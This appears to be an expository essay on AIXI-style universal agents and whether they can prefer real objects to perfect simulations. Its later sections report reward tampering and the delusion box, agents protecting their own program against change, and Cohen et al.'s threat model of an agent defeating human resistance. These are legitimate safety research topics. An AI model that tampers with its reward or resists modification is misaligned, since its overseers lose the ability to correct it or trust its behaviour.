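# Can universal agents value real objects over simulations of them?

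## What a universal agent is and what it is built to want

A universal agent is an idealised decision-maker that gives some weight to every hypothesis in a very broad class of computable ones and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The standard example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It combines sequential decision theory, which specifies how to act when the probability of each consequence is known, with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction, which provides those probabilities when they are unknown. AIXI can be written in one line of mathematics, but no computer can run it. Theorists use it to study what a learner with unlimited computing power would do and what it could value.

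### Actions, percepts and histories

At each step, AIXI sends an action to its world and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a number called the reward. The record of all actions and percepts is the history, and a policy is a rule that picks the next action for any history. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets sent over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from either a human supervisor or a module that checks whether the robot has reached a preset goal. Nonzero rewards can be rare. A chess player, for example, might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 on every other move.

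Most work on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, assumes that the latest percept contains all the relevant information about the past. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, drops that assumption. He considers an agent whose percepts are as rich as video images and whose life is far too short to see every possible image, so it rarely encounters the same situation twice and has to reason from its whole history.

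### The universal prior

An agent that starts in ignorance still needs initial probabilities. Solomonoff obtained them from a universal computer, a machine that can run any program, by imagining that fair coin flips write the program. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program of ℓ bits is 2^−ℓ, and this number is the program's weight. The prior probability of a string *x* is then the total weight of all programs *p* whose output starts with *x*:

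$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here *U* is the universal computer and the star stands for any continuation.

Suppose an agent considers only three programs, with lengths of 10, 11 and 12 bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the weights are 1/1024, 1/2048 and 1/4096, and the agent starts with probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If the 10-bit program fails to predict the next percept, the agent eliminates it. The other two keep their ratio, and their probabilities rise to 2/3 and 1/3. A universal agent does this with all programs at once. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture*, compare the process to that of an ideal scientist, who starts by considering every possible world and rules some out as data come in.

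The method learns quickly, measured by the number of predictions it needs. Solomonoff showed that if a computable probability distribution μ generates a sequence of bits, the squared differences between the prior's predictions and the true probabilities have an expected sum, over infinitely many predictions, of at most about 0.35 × *K*(μ), up to an additive constant. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. Because the sum is finite, the differences must shrink towards zero. Hutter proved a similar convergence for the case in which an agent's actions influence what comes next.

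### The action rule

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version of AIXI as follows, for an agent that is now in step *k* and will live until step *m*:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Read aloud from the left, it goes like this.

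- arg max over *a*_k: take the action that makes everything to the right as large as possible.
- Sum over *o*_k *r*_k: add up over every observation and reward that might come back.
- The dots, down to max over *a*_m and the sum over *o*_m *r*_m: for each of those percepts, take the best next action, add up over the percepts that might follow it, and carry on to the end of life.
- [*r*_k + … + *r*_m]: score each complete imagined future by the rewards in it.
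- The last sum: weigh that future by all programs *q* that would produce it. A program counts if the universal computer, running it on the actions *a*_1 to *a*_m, outputs exactly those observations and rewards, and it contributes 2 to the power of minus its length.

The agent learns through the last sum, whose condition covers the percepts from step 1 onwards, including those already received. A program that gets any past percept wrong therefore contributes nothing. The maxima and sums alternate because the agent will choose its second action only after it has seen the first percept. A chess program looks ahead in much the same way, alternating between its own moves and its opponent's replies.

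With one step left, the arithmetic is easy to follow. Suppose that two programs fit the past, one of 10 bits and one of 11. In the 10-bit world the left button pays 1 and the right button nothing. In the 11-bit world the left button pays nothing and the right button 3. Left then scores 1 × 1/1024 and right scores 3 × 1/2048, which is more. AIXI presses right and so bets on the less probable world, because that world pays better. (The rule omits the division that would turn weights into proper probabilities. The divisor is the same for every action and cannot change which one wins.)

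### Two ways to write down a world

The hypotheses in this rule are world programs, which take actions as input, output percepts, and have internal states. Hutter models the agent and the world as two machines that share one tape for actions and another for percepts. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot read. The world program's work tape can hold whatever the program uses to compute the next percept, such as the positions of planets or the contents of a drawer.

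The other form defines an environment only by the probability of each sequence of percepts given each sequence of actions, written ν(*e*_1…*e*_t ‖ *a*_1…*a*_t), where each *e* is a percept. Such an environment is called a chronological semimeasure. "Chronological" means that no percept depends on actions the agent has yet to take. "Semimeasure" means that the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than one, because some programs stop before they produce another percept and no algorithm can filter out all such programs beforehand. In this form, AIXI predicts percepts with a weighted mixture of all environments, ξ = Σ *w*_ν ν, where every weight *w*_ν is positive, and ξ replaces the last sum in the action rule.

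Both forms give the same predictions. The probability of a percept sequence, given some actions, is the total weight of all world programs that would output it, and these probabilities together define an environment. Hutter states as a theorem that an agent planning over the programs chooses the same actions as an agent planning over these probabilities. For the case without actions, Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that coin-flipped programs and weighted mixtures of probability distributions define exactly the same class of priors. Their proof splits each program for the universal computer into a header, which names a simpler machine, and a remainder, which is that machine's input. The program's weight splits into a factor for each part. Grouping programs by header then turns the sum over programs into a sum over machines, each of which corresponds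 to one distribution. Noisy worlds need no special treatment, since they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

Treating world programs as environments discards information about what the programs contain. Suppose two programs would send the agent the same percepts whatever it did, but one keeps track of a vase in a cupboard that no action can open, and the other has no vase anywhere in its memory. These programs are interaction-equivalent, so as environments they are a single hypothesis whose weight is the sum of the two. This is harmless for prediction and for AIXI, which adds up rewards that both programs deliver alike. But if an agent is supposed to care about the vase, its hypotheses must specify whether the vase exists, and the merged hypothesis doesn't. So the choice between programs and environments, which seems purely notational when the subject is prediction, determines what a utility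 function can refer to.

### Reward and utility

A reward is a number that the agent receives from outside as part of a percept. A utility function is more general. It assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the theorist decides what counts as an outcome, such as a bank balance, a whole life or the state of a galaxy. Hutter defines AIXI's utility as the sum of its future rewards. Rewards are part of percepts, so AIXI's goal depends only on its percepts.

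His reason was that humans will eventually be part of the agent's world and will want to dictate to the agent what is good and what is wrong, which they can do through the reward. In his model, agent and world are two machines that write to each other, and only the reward breaks the symmetry between them. This works as long as the reward tracks what the humans intend. But the rule for choosing actions doesn't refer to that intention, or to the won chess game or tidy room that the humans are rewarding. Leike writes that "Where this reward signal originates does not concern us here", which is reasonable in a thesis about learning. For a question about values, though, the origin of the reward is most of the problem. Alex Mennen complains in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* that the agent can optimise only the input it receives and would tamper with its input channel if it got the chance.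 The usual test case for this worry in the literature is the delusion box, a device that lets an agent choose its own observations.

One can drop rewards and keep the rest of the design. AIXI models only agents that maximise an external reward signal, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend it to utility functions that assign a number to each possible history. Their framework covers agents such as Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which ignore reward and look for surprise. The extension raises the question of what a history is worth if it breaks off, which summing rewards had settled implicitly. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of a world with two actions. The first safely gives a reward of 1, while the second gives a reward of 2 half of the time and otherwise ends the interaction. If the end is death, after which there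 is no more reward, and a reward in step *t* counts for 2^−*t*, then always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. One can also treat the missing probability, which is not assigned to any continuation, as ignorance about what follows, and Wyeth and Hutter see no strong argument that it usually corresponds to a chance of death.

A history-based utility function takes only the history as input. A world-based utility function also takes in the hypothesis, which is a program, or that program's internal states. For a world-based function, a formula written with ξ can't replace the explicit sum over programs, because the probabilities in ξ don't identify individual programs. Mennen therefore has to put the sum back into the rule before he can include a utility for worlds.

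### What AIXI assumes, and what it is good for

AIXI makes two substantial assumptions. The first is that the true world is computable, or at least that its probabilities are, so that it is among the hypotheses. Leike calls this assumption weak because the class of hypotheses is so large, and it is weak compared with what ordinary learning algorithms assume. The second is that the agent and the world interact only through a clean channel, with actions going out and percepts coming in. That holds for a chess program but not for a robot, whose processor sits in the same room as everything else and can overheat or lose power. Theorists call an agent that is a physical part of the world it models an embedded agent, and AIXI's hypotheses cannot represent one.

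The two assumptions are also in tension, because AIXI's hypotheses are computable worlds, and a computable world cannot contain AIXI, which is incomputable. Hutter described AIXI in 2012 as limit-computable, meaning that some program could keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, though nobody could tell when. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that this is false for the standard definition. One reason is that when two actions have equal value, establishing that they do can take infinitely long. An agent that accepts any action within some small margin ε of the best avoids this problem, and it becomes limit-computable if the way the definition handles an endless future is also changed.

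AIXI therefore serves as a theoretical standard, though theorists disagree about how good a standard it is. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable worlds, weighted by the universal prior. Another agent may well do better in a particular world. This optimality depends heavily on the prior, which in turn depends on the choice of universal computer. Leike describes a "dogmatic" prior that locks the agent into a bad policy for as long as the policy keeps yielding some reward, and he concludes that AIXI is optimal only relative to a prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats that warning but still counts AIXI as a gold standard for a single agent that learns from reward. The dispute matters less for a question about values, because a better prior would change which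 worlds AIXI believes in, but its goal would still be a sum of numbers in its percepts.

Suppose an agent wants a real object, such as a living tree, and two worlds fit everything it has ever perceived. One contains the tree, and the other contains a machine that produces the sight and feel of one. AIXI assigns each world a weight but collects the same rewards in both, so it has no reason to prefer either. A universal agent with a different utility function could prefer the first only if its hypotheses represented the difference and its utility function depended on it. If the difference never showed up in any percept, the agent would have to act on its prior alone.

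## What it takes to tell an object from its simulation

Whether a universal agent can prefer a diamond to a simulated diamond depends on four conditions, which are easy to mistake for one another.

- Evidence: could any experiment open to the agent tell the two apart?
- Representation: do the agent's hypotheses include one world with the diamond and a separate one with the simulation?
- Value: can the agent's utility function give those two worlds different scores?
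- Choice: does the difference in score ever change what the agent does?

An agent can meet one condition but not another. It may have excellent instruments but a utility function that doesn't depend on their readings, or it may want only real diamonds but encounter an imitation that no instrument can detect.

### A diamond in a vault

Suppose an agent watches a vault through a camera. It can make a diamond and place it in the vault, or it can switch on a screen that shows the camera a rendered diamond. It can also weigh whatever is in the vault. A real diamond and a good rendering produce the same camera image but different weight readings.

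An imitation is a partial simulation if some action available to the agent would expose it, and a complete simulation if none would. The screen is a partial simulation because the agent has the scale. Without the scale, the same screen would be a complete simulation. If somebody puts a lead weight of the right size on the scale, the imitation passes both tests until the agent gets an X-ray machine.

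A complete simulation can fool even an agent with good instruments. A computer could simulate the vault together with the camera, the scale and the X-ray machine, and send the agent the pictures and readings that a real diamond would have produced, including the measurement errors. If the agent sent for a saw, the computer would simulate the saw as well.

### What weighing can and cannot settle

Suppose the agent starts with a camera picture of a diamond and has three hypotheses that fit it: a real stone lies in the vault (probability 16%), the screen is on (80%), or a computer is simulating the vault and all its instruments (4%). The scale shows a diamond's weight 98% of the time when a stone lies on it and 2% of the time when it is empty. The computer reproduces these errors, so the simulated scale also shows a diamond's weight 98% of the time.

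The agent weighs the contents and gets the weight of a diamond. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of this reading under that hypothesis, which yields 0.1568 for the stone, 0.016 for the screen and 0.0392 for the computed vault. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.212, gives the updated probabilities. The last column repeats the calculation for a second, independent weighing that gives the same reading.

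| Hypothesis | Before weighing | Chance of this reading | After one reading | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | 16% | 98% | 74.0% | 79.9% |
| Screen | 80% | 2% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Computed vault | 4% | 98% | 18.5% | 20.0% |

The screen was five times as probable as the stone at the start, but after two readings the stone is about 480 times as probable as the screen. The probability of the computed vault has also risen, from 4% to 20%, because any evidence for the stone is equally evidence for a perfect imitation of it. The stone is therefore still four times as probable as the computed vault, as it was at the start. Further weighings will bring the agent's confidence in the stone closer to 80%, but never above it.

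### Why the odds stay fixed

The stone and the computed vault are interaction-equivalent. Two hypotheses ν₁ and ν₂ have this property if, for every number of steps *t*, every sequence of actions and every sequence of percepts,

$$\nu_1(e_1\ldots e_t \,\|\, a_1\ldots a_t) = \nu_2(e_1\ldots e_t \,\|\, a_1\ldots a_t).$$

The condition covers all action sequences, including those the agent will never try. If an agent only ever looks through the camera, its odds of stone versus screen also stay the same, but it could change them by using the scale.

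After a history *h*_t, Bayes' rule gives hypothesis ν_i the weight

$$w_i(h_t) = \frac{w_i \,\nu_i(e_1\ldots e_t \,\|\, a_1\ldots a_t)}{\xi(e_1\ldots e_t \,\|\, a_1\ldots a_t)},$$

where *w*_i is its prior weight and ξ is the mixture of all hypotheses. Dividing the weight of ν₁ by the weight of ν₂ removes ξ:

$$\frac{w_1(h_t)}{w_2(h_t)} = \frac{w_1}{w_2}\cdot\frac{\nu_1(e_1\ldots e_t \,\|\, a_1\ldots a_t)}{\nu_2(e_1\ldots e_t \,\|\, a_1\ldots a_t)} = \frac{w_1}{w_2}.$$

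The last fraction is 1 by the definition of interaction-equivalence. This holds for every history that the two hypotheses allow, so the posterior odds always equal the prior odds. The agent's policy makes no difference, because its actions depend only on the history and are therefore equally likely under both hypotheses.

Two interaction-equivalent deterministic programs output the same percepts, so the agent either keeps both or eliminates both at the same step.

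This is consistent with the theorems about how well universal induction learns. Leike and Hutter say that Solomonoff induction converges to the correct belief about any hypothesis, provided the data come from a computable distribution. In that result, a hypothesis is a claim about the data, for instance that the scale will show a diamond's weight on more than half of all future weighings. "There is a stone in the vault and no computer behind it" isn't a claim about the data, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

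So the agent's opinion on the stone and the computed vault comes from its prior. Under the universal prior, odds of 4 to 1 for the stone mean that the program for the computed vault is two bits longer. With a different universal computer, it might be two bits shorter, and the odds would be 1 to 4. As data come in, the choice of computer matters less and less for predicting percepts, but its effect on these odds doesn't shrink, even after a million weighings.

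The agent can't even establish that it is in this position. It can discover that an imitation is partial by finding a test it fails, but the agent can only run finitely many tests, and an imitation that has passed them all might fail the next.

### One function or two programs

Even when no evidence can distinguish two hypotheses, an agent may be able to represent them separately, depending on the form its hypotheses take. An environment is a function, and two functions are the same if they give the same value for every input. Two interaction-equivalent programs therefore become a single hypothesis when written as environments, as with the vase in the cupboard that no action can open. No class of environments can contain the stone and the computed vault as separate hypotheses.

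In the table, the two rows would merge into one with a prior probability of 20%. After two weighings, the agent would be 99.8% certain of this merged hypothesis, which doesn't specify whether the vault contains a stone. A utility function that takes the environment as input can't assign the two cases different values, since it receives the same input in both.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) uses a simpler set-up that allows even fewer distinctions. The agent's hypotheses are functions from strings of actions to perceptions, and its utility function takes only the sequence of perceptions. Its hypotheses therefore don't distinguish the stone from the computed vault. Because its own actions don't enter the score, the agent also gives making a diamond the same score as switching on the screen if it only ever looks afterwards.

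A class of world programs can contain both members of the pair, because programs with different code are distinct even if their outputs are identical. In *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI and related agents in very small worlds, each environment has one function that returns the probability of a percept and another that takes an action and changes the environment's state, which is generally hidden from the agent. Other functions save and restore that state so that the agent can play through imagined futures and then reset the world. A programmer could write two vault environments this way that return identical probabilities but store different contents. They would be separate objects in the computer's memory, each with its own weight.

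### From value to choice

An agent can have the right instruments and hypotheses to tell an object from its simulation and still be indifferent to which one it has. AIXI's own hypotheses can take the form of world programs, and with a scale it can become nearly certain that the screen is on. But if its reward depends on the camera picture, it has no reason to use the scale or do anything about the screen.

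A utility function based on the agent's history of actions and observations can help distinguish a real diamond from a partial simulation, such as a picture on a screen. It can require a diamond's weight on the scale as well as the picture, or it can take into account whether the agent chose to make a diamond or to switch on the screen. But it can't distinguish a real diamond from one in a simulated vault that produces the same history. Only a utility function that also takes the world program as input can score those two cases differently.

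Such scores can change an agent's decision. Making a diamond subtracts 0.3 units of utility, switching on the screen subtracts 0.01, and leaving the vault empty subtracts nothing. An agent that gets 1 unit for a picture of a diamond values making a diamond at 0.70 and switching on the screen at 0.99, so it switches on the screen. An agent that gets 1 unit for a diamond in the vault also values making one at 0.70, but it values switching on the screen at −0.01, so it makes the diamond. It doesn't need to check the result, because its choice depends on what its hypotheses predict about the vault and not on later percepts.

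Now suppose the agent is unsure whether the vault itself is real (with probability *p*) or computed. It gets 1 unit for a real diamond and nothing for a computed one. Since the two worlds are interaction-equivalent, it can't make a diamond in one and save the effort in the other. If that effort subtracts 0.3 units in both worlds, making a diamond is worth *p* − 0.3. At odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a real vault, *p* is 0.8 and the agent makes the diamond, but at odds of 1 to 4, *p* is 0.2 and it leaves the vault empty. So two agents with the same utility function and the same complete record of experience could act differently for the rest of their lives because their designers picked different universal computers.

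But a difference in value doesn't always affect the decision. If nothing in a computed vault matters to the agent, including the cost, then making a diamond is worth 0.7 × *p*. This is positive for any *p* above zero, so the agent behaves as if it were sure the vault was real. If the agent instead gets a bonus of 10 units for being in the real world, the bonus adds the same amount to every option and doesn't change which one is best. The odds between two interaction-equivalent worlds can alter a decision only if different actions are best in each.

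### The objection that there is no difference

Some philosophers would argue that if no experiment could show a difference between the stone and the computed vault, there is none, and the two are correctly counted as one possibility in the class of environments.

Neuber (2021), in *Reichenbach*, reconstructs a 1938 thought experiment by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. People live inside a cube with walls of translucent cloth, and birds fly outside. Each bird casts one shadow on the ceiling and, by way of mirrors, another on a wall. The people see only the shadows, but a physicist notices that they come in matching pairs and concludes that there are birds outside. A positivist, who holds that a statement has meaning only if observation can verify it, replies that everything said about the birds comes from the shadows, so "both modes of speech have the same meaning". Neuber adds that hardly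 any philosopher held this form of positivism by 1938, and Reichenbach used it mainly as a foil.

O. K. Bouwsma attacked the idea of a perfect illusion in 1949. In his story, an evil genius makes a world out of paper, and a young man called Tom sees through it because he knows the difference between paper and the real thing. The genius then makes an illusion that matches our world in every respect, and for Tom nothing is different. In the terms used here, the paper world is a partial simulation and the second world is a complete one. Bouwsma argues that the word "illusion" gets its meaning from illusions that somebody could detect. *The Return of the Evil Genius* groups him with George Berkeley and Hilary Putnam, who also tried to show that this kind of scepticism is incoherent, not merely false.

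Reichenbach answered the positivist with a different test of meaning, under which two statements mean the same thing if every possible observation makes them equally probable. By this test, the claims about the stone and the computed vault differ in meaning, because every observation leaves one claim four times as probable as the other.

It is hard to say what justifies the 4. In the cube, the physicist can point to evidence, because matching shadows are much more probable if one bird causes both than if the match is a coincidence. The philosopher Elliott Sober reads the argument this way. But the positivist can adopt a law that every shadow on the ceiling has a matching shadow on the wall. This law predicts the same shadows as the birds do, so only a prior probability can favour the birds. Ernest Nagel objected in 1938 that Reichenbach had no right to one. Reichenbach defined probabilities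 as relative frequencies, so a prior would require a frequency among many universes, which in Nagel's words are "not so plentiful as blackberries". A universal agent avoids this objection because it gets its prior from the lengths of programs, not from frequencies. But its odds depend on the choice of a universal computer, and there is no evidence for that choice either.

That dependence is less troubling when the difference in length is large. *Belief in the Implied Invisible* describes a photon sent into one of the great voids between galaxy clusters. If the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the photon will eventually be unable to affect the sender. The post rejects the rule that what one can't see doesn't exist, because the rule isn't Bayesian. In a universal prior, a program that follows the ordinary laws of physics keeps the photon, and a program that deletes it needs an extra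 rule. If that rule takes 20 bits, the photon's continued existence is about a million times as probable as its deletion, and will remain so. One commenter objects that Solomonoff induction supplies general laws without mentioning photons, and that people then use those laws to talk about photons. The objection is fair if the hypotheses are distributions over data. If they are world programs, the photon can be part of a program's internal state, though somebody still has to say which part.

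People also act on beliefs of this kind. The same post imagines a spaceship bound for a distant supercluster, where it will found a colony after cosmic expansion has cut off all contact with home. Nobody would send it if they thought it would vanish on the way. Reichenbach made a similar point about life insurance. Whether the world goes on after a person's death or disappears at that moment makes no difference to anything the person will experience, yet positivists buy policies for their families. The best-known case is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974. The machine would give its user any experiences they liked, with no memory of having plugged in, and Nozick expected most people to refuse because they want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. A refusal could also come from attachment to one's present life, which weakens the example as evidence about values.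 It still shows that such a preference is intelligible, and that a person can act on it when choosing even though no later experience would reveal the difference.

A verificationist can reply that somebody observes the outcome in two of these cases, since the colonists know whether they arrived and the family knows whether the money came. But for a universal agent this reply concedes the point, because the colonists' experiences never appear among the agent's percepts. They are facts about the world's internal state, like the stone in the vault, so an agent that cares about them already has a utility function that depends on more than its history. Some statements can also never be checked by anyone. *The Fabric of Real Things* gives the example that on a certain day in 2003 the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly formed a chocolate cake, and calls this claim meaningful and false.

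The objection is right that world programs draw too many distinctions. Reichenbach separated choices between equivalent descriptions, such as miles and kilometres, from choices that change what one can go on to state. A program that stores the diamond's position in miles and one that stores it in kilometres have different code but may be interaction-equivalent. The same is true of the program with the stone and the program with the computed vault. The hypothesis class treats each pair as two programs with fixed odds. Most people would call the miles and kilometres programs two descriptions of one world, and a utility function that values diamonds should score them equally. No percept will show the agent which pairs to score equally, so the utility function has to specify them.

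## Agents that judge only what they perceive

An agent with a history-based utility function can't prefer a real object to a complete simulation of it. Some available action would expose a partial simulation, but the agent will take that action, or care about the result, only if doing so increases its utility. The delusion box tests this case, because an agent that has learned about the box knows which of its percepts come from the world and which it has made up.

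### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, divided the agent's world into an inner environment and a box. At each step the inner environment produces an observation, written *o*ᵉ_t. The box applies a program *d*_t to it, and the agent receives the output:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t), \qquad a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t\rangle$$

The agent's action *a*_t has two parts: *a*ᵉ_t, which affects the inner environment, and the program for the box. At first the program passes every observation on unchanged. The inner environment can't read the program, so it doesn't react when the agent changes it. The agent doesn't initially know that its actions have two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to become as confident as necessary that the box exists.

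The four agents all weigh world programs by a prior ρ and maximise expected utility. They differ in what they count as utility and in which future steps matter to them.

| Agent | Utility at a step | Steps that count | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in the latest percept, from 0 to 1 | The next *m*, equally | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations meet the goal, at most once | All, each worth half the one before | Shows itself the observations that meet the goal |
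| Prediction-seeking | 1 for a correct prediction of the next observation | The next *m*, equally | Shows itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the prior weight of all worlds that still fit the history | Only the one *m* steps ahead | Mostly leaves it alone |

Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments", because they don't have rigorous proofs for all of them.

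The reward-seeker is the simplest case. Let *P* be the probability that the box exists, and *r̄* the average reward the agent expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least *P*, and not using it is worth at most *P* × *r̄* + (1 − *P*), so the agent uses it once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r̄*), if not sooner. For an average reward of 0.5, that threshold is two thirds. This bound is cautious because it assumes that, in a world without a box, an agent that tries to use one gets nothing, while an agent that doesn't try gets the maximum reward. If a failed attempt loses the agent no reward, any probability above zero is enough. The weak point is the assumption about exploration, because an agent with the kind of dogmatic prior that Leike describes might never try the box. An agent that does know about the box has no reason to abstain. It can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of the observation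 intact, so it doesn't have to blind itself.

Delay matters more to the goal-seeker, because each step halves the value of its goal. Suppose that reaching the goal takes ten steps in the inner environment, but a sequence of three observations would satisfy the utility function. The box is then worth at least *P*/8 and reaching the real goal at most 1/1024, so the agent uses the box once *P* exceeds 1/128. This argument requires that the box satisfy the utility function sooner than the inner environment can, and that the function depend only on observations, which is how Ring and Orseau define the goal. A function that also depended on actions could exclude observations that the agent had programmed itself.

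Prediction-seekers prefer the box, and knowledge-seekers prefer the inner environment. Suppose sixteen equally probable worlds fit the history. All of them have a box, and the next observation from the inner environment would be 0 in eight worlds and 1 in the other eight. A prediction-seeker that looks at the inner environment will be right half the time. If it programs the box to output 0, the next observation is 0 in all sixteen worlds, so it is certain to be right. A knowledge-seeker tries to eliminate worlds, and it eliminates eight by looking at the inner environment but none by using the box.

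Ring and Orseau generalise this for the prediction-seeker with a result about the number of errors. An ideal predictor makes roughly −log₂ ρ(*q*) errors in a world *q*. If the worlds with a box have a joint prior weight of 2^−50 and the true world has a weight of 2^−1000, the agent needs about 50 errors to become confident that there is a box, but about 1,000 in total to learn its world. By using the box, it can avoid most of the other 950. The box prevents only a finite number of errors, because in a deterministic world a predictor that doesn't use it eventually stops making errors too. So the argument works for an inner environment that is too complex to learn within the agent's horizon.

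The argument for the knowledge-seeker is that real observations can reduce the weight of the worlds consistent with its observations towards that of the true world alone, while the box can never reduce it below the joint weight of all worlds with a box. But the statement covers only an optimal agent that already fully knows the true environment, and it rules out only consistent use of the box. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence, because it alone behaves as designed.

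The knowledge-seeker declines the box because it can't learn anything from observations that it wrote itself, not because it values real objects. It prefers the outside world because the outside world is more surprising, but an imitation can be more surprising than the original. Given a choice between a real diamond that it understands completely and a screen showing an unpredictable film, it would watch the film.

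### When the world can change the agent

In the setup described so far, nothing can stop an agent from using the box forever. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the inner environment read and rewrite the agent's program. They introduce a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its program is still the original and 0 otherwise.

The optimal reward-seeker behaves exactly like the survival agent when the only other program it can turn into is a "simpleton" that always sets the box's output to 0. The agent gets the maximum reward while its own program is running and nothing once the simpleton takes over, so protecting its program is the same as maximising its reward. This would not hold if the simpleton kept the reward at 1, because the reward-seeker would then lose nothing by turning into it.

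Goal-seekers and prediction-seekers have to replace their observations to benefit from the box, but then they can't see threats to their program. A goal-seeker might first look for a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating with its surroundings, and only then use the box. Or it might pursue its goal without using the box. The knowledge-seeker also has to protect its program to keep learning, but survival alone doesn't satisfy it.

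An agent that has secured a perfect stream of percepts may still care a lot about the real world, but only because real objects can threaten or protect that stream. For example, it would cut down a real tree that might fall on its computer.

### Near and distant causes of reward

In Ring and Orseau's paper, the agent already knows how the box works. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an advanced agent would have reason to find out for itself whether it can manipulate its reward. People give an agent a large reward to tell it that something about the world satisfies them, and leave it to work out what that is. The agent might conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne write that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent".

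Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each chess game it wins on a computer. The computer records the result in a memory cell, and the agent's reward is whatever number the cell contains. The reward could depend on the distant cause, winning the game, or on the near cause, the number in the cell, and both hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. The agent can test them by losing a game and writing a 1 into the cell. If it still gets the reward, the distant-cause hypothesis is false.

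The reward will arrive, because the near hypothesis correctly describes how the machine works. In the vault example, better instruments helped the agent expose an imitation diamond, but here a good experiment supports the cause that the designers didn't intend. Punishing the agent doesn't help either. If people notice the tampering and set the cell to 0, the near hypothesis also predicts a reward of 0. The agent then learns that it should tamper in a way that people can't undo.

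Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how many games are left. Suppose the agent has *N* games to play and wins half of them when it plays honestly, for an expected total of *N*/2. It gives the near hypothesis a probability *p*. If it spends the first game on the test, it gets a reward for all *N* games if the near hypothesis is true, and wins half of the remaining *N* − 1 games if the distant one is. The test has the higher expected reward when

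$$pN + (1-p)\,\frac{N-1}{2} > \frac{N}{2}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{1}{N+1}.$$

With 1,000 games left, it is enough for the agent to give the near hypothesis a probability of about one in a thousand, but with one game left, the agent needs to think it more likely than not.

Cohen and his co-authors rely on six assumptions, which Cohen, in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, defends one by one:

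1. A sufficiently advanced agent generates hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It probably doesn't have a strong initial bias against the near hypothesis.
4. Testing the two hypotheses is possible, and cheap according to both.
5. If people can't conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with enough available actions.
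6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a game, if winning is possible.

The first four make it likely that the agent will test its reward channel. The other two support the further claim that it would succeed against human resistance, with catastrophic consequences. That claim goes beyond the question of what the agent values.

The most actively debated objection is that an agent trained with rewards may not be trying to get rewards. It may just want to win at chess, and people who know that a drug would feel wonderful often refuse it because they care about other things. Cohen replies that an agent that ignores where rewards come from can't do some tasks well. For example, an agent that gets fifty attempts at each of many unfamiliar video games has to work out what produces the reward in each game and then do it. He says people are indifferent to their own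 reward signals because of innate drives that didn't come from reinforcement learning. Critics can answer that an agent could pursue a game's score while ultimately wanting something else. Whether trained systems ultimately want reward is an open question, but AIXI maximises reward by definition.

The third assumption is more vulnerable for a universal agent. If an agent has only seen chessboards, a short program can encode the hypothesis that the world is a chessboard and winning is rewarded. The near hypothesis has to describe a physical world containing a computer with a memory cell. If that takes 30 more bits, the universal prior makes the near hypothesis about a billion times less probable, and by the formula above the agent would need about a billion games to justify the test. Cohen accepts this for chess but argues that an agent doing useful work in the economy would have to model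 the physical world anyway, so the near hypothesis would need few extra bits.

One can also design an agent to violate one of the assumptions. A short-sighted agent violates the fourth, because a test takes up a large part of the future it cares about. An agent that closely imitates humans, or is pessimistic about the unknown, may violate the second by declining experiments that a reward-maximiser would find worthwhile. To violate the fifth, Cohen proposes locking the agent and its human operator in a sealed room until the end of the period over which the agent counts rewards. These designs may keep the agent from tampering, but they don't make it prefer the won game to the number in the cell.

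### Replacing the reward with a utility function

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, removes the reward from the agent's objective and lets the agent score whole histories. In AIXI's action rule, this changes only the bracket that adds up the rewards:

$$[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,] \;\longrightarrow\; U(a_1e_1\ldots a_me_m)$$

The rest of the rule can stay the same, but the agent now calculates the score itself, using the function *U* it has when it chooses, instead of predicting the number it will receive from outside.

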